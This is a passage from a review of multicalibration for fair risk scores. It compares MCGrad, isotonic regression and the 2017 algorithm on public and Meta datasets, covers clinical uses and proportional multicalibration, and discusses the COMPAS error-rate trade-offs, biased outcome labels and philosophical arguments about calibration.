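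Hansen and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Detommaso and colleagues (2024), who used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence in their answers, focusing on overall confidence rather than protected groups. Detommaso and colleagues also had difficulty with the standard algorithm, and limited overfitting by stopping when slices became too small or when squared error on held-out data stopped falling. DistilBERT has fewer than 90 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so its results are weak evidence about current language models.

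### MCGrad on public datasets

Tax and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using MCGrad, their method based on boosted decision trees. They tested it on 11 public datasets, including the five tabular datasets that Hansen and colleagues used and six national surveys of 616,000 to 3.2 million people each. Every model they post-processed was a logistic regression.

They measured error with Guy and colleagues' metric, which divides each group's error by its expected noise. On groups generated automatically by combining attributes, MCGrad had the lowest worst-group error on 10 of the 11 datasets and reduced it by 56% on average. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10%, and the 2017 algorithm by 1%. This comparison favours MCGrad because it could use all the attributes, while the 2017 algorithm could correct only a short list of groups.

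The methods performed more similarly on the listed groups, which numbered fewer than 15 in each dataset. MCGrad reduced the worst error by 54% on average, compared with 51% for another tree-based method, 36% for the 2017 algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression. MCGrad performed best on five datasets.

Tax and colleagues also report the worst-group smooth ECE on the listed groups. Hansen and colleagues used the same measure, so it helps show why their conclusions differ.

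| Dataset | People | Logistic regression alone | Isotonic regression | 2017 algorithm | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit Default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| HMDA | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| ACS Mobility | 616,207 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| ACS Public Insurance | 1,123,374 | 0.103 | 0.105 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
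| ACS Travel | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| ACS Health Insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| ACS Employment | 3,207,990 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

On the two smallest datasets, neither multicalibration method was clearly better than leaving the model alone. On the national surveys, both reduced the error substantially, but isotonic regression usually did not. It increased the error on ACS Travel, which records whether people have long commutes. Isotonic regression fits a single curve for everyone, so it cannot correct a model whose scores are too high in one group and too low in another.

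Noise cannot explain the largest improvements. In a survey of 3.2 million people, a group with 0.5% of them has about 16,000 members. Even if only a tenth of those members were in the test set, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 0.01. The worst-group error on ACS Health Insurance fell by 0.07.

The noise-scaled metric gives similar results for the automatically generated groups, for which Tax and colleagues give no minimum size. Before post-processing, the largest error was 4.0 times its noise scale on MEPS and 3.6 times on Credit Default. If every score were right, the largest error among 1,000 separate groups would have a median of about 3.8 times its noise scale, so these values are little evidence of miscalibration. On ACS Employment, MCGrad reduced the value from 87 to 7. A value of 7 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so much data it corresponds to an error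 of only about 0.002 on the scale of the whole population.

### MCGrad at Meta

Tax and colleagues also report results for models that Meta uses. On one platform, 27 models used boosted decision trees followed by Platt scaling. Live tests compared each with a version that used MCGrad instead. The MCGrad version was significantly better on the model's chosen measure in 24 of the 27 and replaced the existing model in those cases.

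MCGrad also improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, for 24 models and left it unchanged for the other three. Platt scaling normally preserves the ranking of scores because its curve always rises. MCGrad can reorder people because it uses other attributes in addition to their scores, so it may add predictive information as well as recalibrating the scores.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared more than 120 models with and without MCGrad. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them and overall ECE for 86%. The median reduction was 1.4% for log loss and 54% for ECE. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%.

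Results were worse for a minority of models. In the later round, the worst tenth of models had log loss rise by at least 1.75% and ECE by at least 26%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations.

The results from Meta are good evidence that MCGrad improves predictions overall, but they contain no calibration figures for separate groups and do not show how small the affected groups were or whether their errors fell. On the second platform, the models had no other recalibration for comparison, so Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have achieved some of the same reduction in ECE.

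### Why the verdicts differ

Tax and colleagues write that their findings contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. Much of the disagreement disappears when the datasets are similar. Both teams found little or no improvement on MEPS and Credit Default, and both found some on HMDA. Tax and colleagues saw their largest improvements on national surveys several times the size of any of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets. Hansen and colleagues also had more success on their image and text datasets, most of which were larger than their tabular ones.

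The models differed too. Logistic regression adds up the effects of separate attributes, so without combined attributes as inputs, it can miss patterns such as a different effect of age for men and women. Boosted trees can learn those patterns. Hansen and colleagues' random forest had a worst-group error of 0.046 on ACS Income without post-processing. Tax and colleagues' logistic regression followed by MCGrad had a worst-group error of 0.050 on the same dataset and groups. The test samples differed, but the similar errors suggest that training a stronger model could sometimes replace post-processing.

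MCGrad's gains in accuracy may have the same source. On the national version of ACS Income, it lowered the log loss of logistic regression from 0.471 to 0.392. A variant labeled "group features" in the results lowered it only to 0.461. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the other attributes, not from correcting the protected groups. A boosted model trained directly on the same data would be a useful comparison. But the models in Meta's live tests were already boosted trees, so a weak starting model does not explain the improvements there.

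The choice of groups explains why MCGrad's advantage varies. MCGrad did much better than the other methods on the automatically generated groups, which those methods were not set up to correct. On the short lists of groups, the 2017 algorithm matched MCGrad in several of the large surveys.

The improvements on large surveys appear under both smooth ECE and the noise-scaled metric. The choice of metric matters more on small datasets, where the unscaled worst-group error mostly reflects noise.

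The studies chose settings by different criteria, which probably explains much of their disagreement about accuracy. Hansen and colleagues used worst-group error alone, which can favour a predictor that is calibrated but uninformative. MCGrad's early stopping uses log loss, which penalises uninformative scores. Log loss is also less noisy than worst-group error because every person contributes to it. MCGrad's default settings came from tests on 35 of Meta's datasets, so users do not need to set aside their own data for tuning.

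### Data augmentation for very small groups

Reserving data does the most harm to groups that have little of it. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, tested whether artificial training examples could help. They used Mixup, which blends the records and outcomes of two randomly chosen people. For example, blending 70% of someone who has a job with 30% of someone who does not gives an outcome of 0.7. Fair Mixup, a later version, pairs members of a minority group with non-members and penalises the model for treating them differently.

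They predicted employment and income in 10 US states over four years, for 80 tasks in total. The groups, up to 81 of them, were disabled people, racial groups, and disabled members of each racial group. Up to 55 of the groups each made up at most 0.25% of the population. For each task and method, they took the average of the percentage change in accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally, and the percentage reduction in the largest calibration gap.

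| Method, with all groups included | Employment | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +2.9 | +1.2 |
| Fair Mixup, four versions | −2.3 to −3.4 | −3.3 to −4.3 |
| 2017 multicalibration algorithm | +8.3 | +9.9 |
| Mixup and multicalibration | +10.4 | +11.6 |

Adjusted accuracy fell by no more than 1.25% on average, so a score of +10.4 means the largest gap shrank by about 21%. Mixup combined with multicalibration was the best method in six of the ten pairings of task and group collection. Fair Mixup helped only when the task was to predict employment and disabled people were the sole group.

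Noise makes these results hard to interpret. The smallest group had about 30 members on average in the training, validation and test data combined. A racial group could qualify with a single disabled member in each of the three sets. Halevy and colleagues reported the largest gap without adjusting it for noise.

This measure can even be better for a wrong score than for the correct one. Suppose a score range contains only one person, whose true probability is 0.3. A score of 0.3 gives an expected gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a score of 0 gives one of 0.3. Averaging over 40 datasets makes it unlikely that the overall improvement was a coincidence, but it does not remove this bias. The smaller gaps may therefore reflect better calibration, more extreme scores or both.

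Multicalibration also made the results worse when disabled people were the only group, with scores of −15.3 for employment and −17.8 for income. This was a large group, averaging about 26,000 people per employment dataset. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the neural network was already better calibrated for disabled people than for small racial groups, so fixed adjustments helped them less. Their measure also made no exception for score ranges with few people, so one such range could have determined the result.

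### Clinical models

Medical researchers have used multicalibration with much larger groups. In 2021, Barda and colleagues applied it to two widely used risk scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures, and reported better calibration in subgroups. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, their study covered more than a million patients for each score and defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Each subgroup had at least 5,000 members.

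Barda and colleagues tested the new scores on the 30% of patients whose data the algorithm had not used, and estimated uncertainty by resampling 200 times. A subgroup with 5,000 members in the full data would have about 1,500 in the test set. If its outcome rate were 5%, the noise in its measured gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. The study could therefore detect fairly small errors in every subgroup it included, but it provides no evidence about groups of a few hundred. All the patients came from the same Israeli health organisation, so the study did not test the scores elsewhere.

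An earlier project used multicalibration without individual outcomes. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, adjusted an existing model's predictions to match published death rates by age and sex. They had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses, but decided the published figures were not reliable enough. The project shows that the algorithm can use group averages from other sources. However, it did not test the algorithm on small groups, and errors in the published rates would have carried over into the predictions.

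*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applied multicalibration, with a tolerance of 0.01, to groups defined by single attributes and by combinations of attributes, such as Asian women. To limit overfitting, the researchers corrected only slices with more than 0.1% of the sample. In a sample of 100,000 patients, such a slice could have just over 100 people. If $p(1-p)$ were 0.16, the standard error of the outcome rate in a slice that small would be about 0.04, four times the tolerance. The algorithm would then often correct noise, so a minimum share protects against overfitting only when the sample is large enough.

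Simpler methods can also be enough in hospitals. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examined a model in use at a large New York health system. Logistic recalibration, which has the same form as Platt scaling, improved the model's calibration both overall and across patient subgroups. It generally did better than a simpler correction that only matches the average score to the overall outcome rate.

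## Which kinds of subgroup fairness does multicalibration secure, and which does it not?

Multicalibration rules out one kind of unfairness. If a listed group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the average score among its members with similar scores cannot be too high or too low by more than the tolerance α, except in score ranges that contain very few of them.

Multicalibration is a guarantee about averages. If α is 0.05 and many women over 60 score 0.30, between 25% and 35% of them have the outcome, but some may have true probabilities far from 0.30. The guarantee covers only the scores and the recorded outcome, not the decisions people make with the scores.

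### The case for the guarantee

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to prevent discrimination like that of the lender described earlier, who gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low score. Suppose a fifth of the community have a true repayment probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.2. The lender gives them all the base rate, 0.34, so nobody there gets a loan if the approval threshold is 0.8.

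Suppose a simple rule, such as having no debts and a steady job, picks out the creditworthy fifth, and there are enough of them to list as a group. With a tolerance of 0.05, their average score must be at least 0.85 in every score range that contains more than a few of them, so nearly all of them would qualify for a loan.

Multicalibration protects intersections of groups in the same way. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a population split evenly by race and by sex, in which a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. Yet it rejects every Black woman. Miscalibration can go unnoticed in the same way, as the earlier four-cell examples showed, unless the intersections are on the list of groups.

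Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider it an advantage that the list of subgroups doesn't have to mention race or sex, because giving groups special treatment based on sensitive attributes can be illegal.

Multicalibration also does not conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their scores to match everyone else's would mislead them, and basing the prediction on ancestry alone would be crude. Multicalibration requires the company to predict accurately within both populations, even if this produces more false alarms among Ashkenazi Jews.

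### Who chooses the groups?

Multicalibration gives no guarantee for a group that is not on the list, even if that group lies inside a listed one. The four-cell examples showed how errors in such subgroups can cancel.

Multicalibration also guarantees nothing for groups below the size limit γ. This conflicts with the principle of "minimal justice" that Himmelreich and colleagues defend, under which the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. The limit has a practical justification, because the data needed grow at least in proportion to 1/γ. This explains why a developer cannot give very small groups the same guarantee, but it does not make the unequal treatment of those groups fair.

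Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include every large enough group that a limited program can identify, rather than choosing groups by hand. Kearns and colleagues also use very large collections, but define the groups only by protected attributes such as race and sex. Neither team allows groups chosen after seeing the errors. Kearns and colleagues point out that if such groups counted, any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it misclassified.

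*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) describes and criticises a third view, held by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. Eva thinks it too demanding to require a statistical criterion for all groups, and would require it only for those that matter for social, political, economic or historical reasons. In his example, an insurer gives some young and some old drivers the same 5% risk score, although their true risks are 3.75% and 2.5% respectively, so the score overstates the old drivers' risk by more. Among drivers scored at 10%, the error favours old drivers instead, and Eva concludes that the insurer treats neither age group unfairly overall.

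Hu replies that this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, whose unfair treatment is offset by a benefit to someone else. Hu's complaint is consistent with multicalibration, which checks each score range separately and so would not let the two errors cancel. But the same complaint applies to any unlisted group within a listed one.

In practice, the groups still depend on people's choices. A lender that never records disability, for example, cannot list disabled applicants as a group. Even MCGrad, which needs no list, can only find groups that depend on the attributes its users supply.

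In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) study what a developer can do when data on group membership is missing. A proxy is another attribute that helps predict membership, but calibration for the proxy group can hide errors in the real group. Suppose 80% of the people in a proxy group are true members, with scores that are 5 points too low, and the other 20% have scores that are 20 points too high. The average gap is zero, so an audit of the proxy group would find no error.

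### Equal tolerances and unequal percentage errors

Multicalibration allows the same absolute gap at every score, which can mean a much larger percentage error for groups with low base rates. With a tolerance of 0.05, two groups whose members have the same score could have the following outcome rates.

| Score in both groups | Lowest outcome rate allowed | Highest outcome rate allowed | Ratio of highest to lowest |
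|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

If the scores predict hospital admission, patients from one group who score 0.10 might be admitted three times as often as patients from another group with the same score. In *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) warn that doctors could learn to trust the scores for some groups and distrust them for others.

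They propose proportional multicalibration, which limits each gap to a fraction of the outcome rate. If a slice (the members of one group in one score range) has outcome rate $\bar y$ and average score $\bar r$, the requirement is

$$|\bar y - \bar r| \le \alpha\,\bar y.$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, the largest permitted gap between the score and the outcome rate is 0.08 if the outcome rate is 0.80, but only 0.01 if it is 0.10. For a given score $r$, the outcome rate lies between $r/(1+\alpha)$ and $r/(1-\alpha)$. Whatever the score, the outcome rates of two groups that share it can differ by a factor of at most $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, which is about 1.22 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

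The algorithm differs slightly from the original. It corrects a slice when the gap exceeds a fraction α of the outcome rate, rather than α itself. It skips slices whose outcome rate is below a minimum, because percentage error is hard to control when the rate is close to zero. It therefore still gives no guarantee for the groups with the rarest outcomes, which can have the largest percentage errors.

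The stricter standard also needs more data where outcomes are rare. Estimating an outcome rate $p$ with a standard error of $\alpha p$ requires $(1-p)/(\alpha^2 p)$ people. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, that is 25 people when the rate is 0.8, 900 when it is 0.1 and 9,900 when it is 0.01.

La Cava and colleagues tested the method on records of 173,561 emergency department cases, in which the hospital admitted 11% of Black women, 18% of Black men, 36% of white women and 42% of white men. They trained logistic regressions and random forests to predict admission, then applied each kind of multicalibration, repeating the experiment 100 times with different splits of the data. The following figures come from a 2022 preprint, *Proportional Multicalibration*, and the published version revised them.

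| Measure | Trials in which the original model was best | Trials in which multicalibration was best | Trials in which proportional multicalibration was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients by risk | 5 | 88 | 6 |
| Largest absolute gap | 8 | 21 | 70 |
| Largest percentage gap | 0 | 27 | 72 |
| Largest ratio between groups | 0 | 36 | 63 |

Proportional multicalibration reduced the largest percentage gap by 40% for logistic regression and 79% for random forests, and changed ranking quality by less than 0.1%. Ordinary multicalibration could approach these results with a very small tolerance, but needed about five times as many corrections on average. Under the best settings, the largest remaining percentage gap with proportional multicalibration was still 29% for logistic regression and 33% for random forests, compared with 33% and 36% with ordinary multicalibration.

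These measures are maxima over groups and score ranges, so some of the remaining error is probably noise. The data included only 170 American Indian or Alaska Native men, about 34 of whom would be in a test set. The algorithm's guarantee also covers only groups with a minimum share of the population, which La Cava and colleagues set at 5% or 10%. Only five of the 14 combinations of ethnicity and sex reach 5%.

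Percentage error is not always the better standard, partly because it depends on which outcome the model predicts. Suppose 5% of a group need admission and the group's average score is 0.10. The error is 100% of the admission rate. If the model predicted discharge instead, the group's outcome rate would be 95% and its average score 0.90, an error of about 5%. The absolute gap is 0.05 either way. Percentage error makes sense when one outcome matters more than its absence, as when doctors look for the few patients who need urgent care. For a lender with a threshold of 0.8, the absolute gap near 0.8 matters more.

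### Why equal error rates do not follow

Much of the public argument about fair risk scores has been about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

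Both claims can be true. The false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of people without the outcome whom a tool flags as high risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the proportion of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, relates these to the base rate $p$ and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the proportion of flagged people who have the outcome:

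$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The formula follows from counting. The tool correctly flags a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. Multiplying by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the fraction it wrongly flags, and dividing that by $1-p$ gives the FPR, the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. If two groups have the same PPV, below 1, but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the tool flags nobody correctly.

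Consider two groups of 1,000 people in which everyone has a true probability of either 0.2 or 0.8. A model gives each person exactly the right score, and the court flags those who score 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| People who score 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Outcome rate among those flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 680 = 6% |
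| False negative rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 160 of 320 = 50% |

These scores are the true probabilities, so they satisfy multicalibration for any collection of groups. Yet among people who never reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, without any threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the records allow perfect prediction.

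A short calculation shows why. In a group with base rate $b$, let $u$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $w$ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to $b$, so

$$b\,u + (1-b)\,w = b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-b)\,w = b\,(1-u).$$

If $u$ and $w$ are the same in both groups, then either the groups have equal base rates (the same $b/(1-b)$) or prediction is perfect ($w=0$ and $u=1$). In the example, $u$ is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and $w$ is 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

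The calculation uses only the match between each group's average score and its base rate, so weakening multicalibration to multiaccuracy would not remove the conflict. Using approximate versions of the conditions would not remove it either, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these can hold together only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated for both groups, and its PPV was similar at the higher cut-offs. By the formula, if the PPV and FNR had been exactly equal for both groups, the FPR would have been about 63% higher for Black defendants. At least some of the difference in error rates was therefore unavoidable for a tool with equal PPV in both groups.

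### Should error rates be equal?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination, using the example of a weather forecast. On each of ten days, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts match how often it rained in each city. The mayor of A could still complain that A's sunny days had much higher rain forecasts than B's. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the forecaster could not have treated them differently.

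The example shows that a forecaster can have unequal error rates without making any mistake. It doesn't settle who should bear unavoidable errors, because a defendant who would not have reoffended has a claim to fair treatment that a sunny day does not. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equalising error rates is a good idea in some settings, including as a deliberate form of "corrective discrimination".

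In the numerical case, the most accurate way to equalise both error rates using only these scores is to flag about 338 of the 500 high scorers in group A, chosen at random, and all 200 high scorers in group B plus about 65 of its low scorers. The FPR is then about 14% and the FNR 46% in both groups. The court makes about 536 mistakes instead of 400, and it treats people with the same score differently because of their group. Some people will accept this to get equal error rates, while others will consider the different treatment a greater injustice than unequal error rates.

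Kearns and colleagues developed the main alternative to multicalibration for large collections of groups. They require similar error rates, or similar rates of favourable decisions, in every subgroup. For false positives, the difference between a subgroup's false positive rate (FPR) and the overall FPR, multiplied by the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and do not have the outcome, must not exceed a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.005 and the share is 1%, the FPRs can differ by up to 50 percentage points, so this criterion protects small groups as weakly as population-weighted calibration does.

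Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a subgroup with unequal error rates is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the same computationally hard problem that limits multicalibration. Their algorithm is again a game, in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation. They tested a practical version on a dataset about communities and crime, with groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes. This version approximately equalised false positive rates across the groups while still making useful predictions.

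The main difference between the two approaches is that the true probabilities always satisfy multicalibration, but decisions based on them can violate equal error rates, as in the example. This conflict is more common with more subgroups, because some pairs will almost certainly have different base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe two populations of students, where the strongest students apply to study engineering in one and business in the other. Even if error rates were equal between the populations as a whole, forcing them to be equal among engineering applicants and among business applicants would be unfair to qualified people in both populations.

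### Biased outcomes and missing information

Multicalibration compares scores with the outcome in the records. Suppose the recorded outcome is $y$, but the outcome that really matters is $z$. Among the members of any slice,

$$\mathbb{E}[z - p(x)] = \mathbb{E}[y - p(x)] + \mathbb{E}[z - y].$$

Multicalibration keeps the first term on the right small but does not affect the second, which is how much the records misrepresent that slice.

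Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health needs. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

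Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. They traced the difference to the algorithm's use of the cost of care, instead of illness, as the outcome to predict. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

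The algorithm's task was to predict costs, and it did so equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study that used the case to test a method for detecting bias. The algorithm could therefore have passed an audit of calibration against costs.

Calibration on more groups could even make such a problem worse. Suppose that among equally sick patients, 40% of those who are white and 30% of those who are Black go on to have high costs. A model that ignores race might give them all similar scores. A model calibrated for each race at each level of illness must score the white patients 0.40 and the Black patients 0.30, which reproduces the difference in spending more closely.

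The remedy was to change the outcome that the scores predict. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. Multicalibration would be more useful with an outcome like this, because it could then show which groups' health needs the scores understate.

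Missing information can also cause problems, even when the outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the members will repay with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The lender has detailed records for group A and can tell the two halves apart, but it has almost no records for group B. The best available scores are 0.9 or 0.1 in group A and 0.5 for everyone in group B. With a threshold of 0.8, half of group A get loans and nobody in group B does. The scores are multicalibrated for every group the lender can identify, and the lender would need better records to tell which members of group B are likely to repay.

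Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call unfair data the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address. They add that even unlimited, accurate data might not be enough. For example, members of a community may have lower salaries because of past discrimination, and so actually be less likely to repay a loan. A calibrated score would correctly reflect that lower chance, and the lender would still have to decide whether to give them preferential treatment.

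### Fair scores and just decisions

The effect of a score depends on what people do with it. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups then differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk score adds two years, such people in group A of the earlier example serve about 0.28 years longer on average than those in group B. Some American courts instead use risk scores to decide who receives support. A false positive then brings extra help, so group A has the advantage.

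This supports Loi and Heitz's conclusion in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022). They treat fairness as the absence of discrimination, and argue that whether it requires calibration within groups or equal error rates may depend on the case. An example in which one of these criteria seems essential therefore cannot show that fairness always requires it.

Other philosophers give calibration more importance. Brian Hedden and Robert Long, whose 2021 articles Hu discusses, both stress what a decision maker can infer from a score. In Hedden's version, calibrated scores have the same evidential value whichever group a person belongs to. If a score of 0.8 meant a 90% risk for men and a 70% risk for women, a judge who treated men and women with that score alike would in effect be applying different standards to them. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar reason for treating calibration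 as a fairness condition. Without it, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

Hu rejects this argument because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 out of 10 to equal numbers of people in eight groups, defined by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

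| Emily considered as | Outcome rate among people who score 8 |
|---|---|
| A white person | 80% |
| A 20-year-old | 80% |
| A white 20-year-old | 80% |
| A woman | 67.5% |
| A white woman aged 20 | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. A judge could conclude from calibration by race that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black defendant's 8, but this assumes that race is the right basis for judging her. Choosing that basis is the reference class problem, and Hu argues that calibration presupposes an answer to it. A judge who already had a method for finding the right reference class for each person could look up the outcome rate directly and would not need calibration.

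The natural reply is to list more groups. If the list included all eight combinations and the tolerance were small, Emily's score would have to be close to 0.70. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make individual predictions more accurate, but denies that it gives scores the same meaning for everyone, because some further attribute could always change the probability. Hu argues that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group.

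This objection is strong against the claim that a calibrated score gives a person's individual risk, but weaker against Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' more modest claim, which concerns only groups that a limited program can identify from the available data. A judge who knows only Emily's race, age and sex could not improve on 0.70. If the file also records a disability that the list omits, the judge may have good reason to depart from the score.

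Hedden also defends a middle position, in which calibration protects people from unfairness "in virtue of" their membership in a group. Hu answers that a model combines many features and does not normally treat someone as a woman or as a white person. A calibration gap for women shows that their scores are wrong on average, but not that any particular woman's score is wrong because she is a woman. Showing that would take other evidence, such as how the model uses sex or how few women were in its training data. Hu leaves open that calibration could still be a useful diagnostic in the search for such causes.
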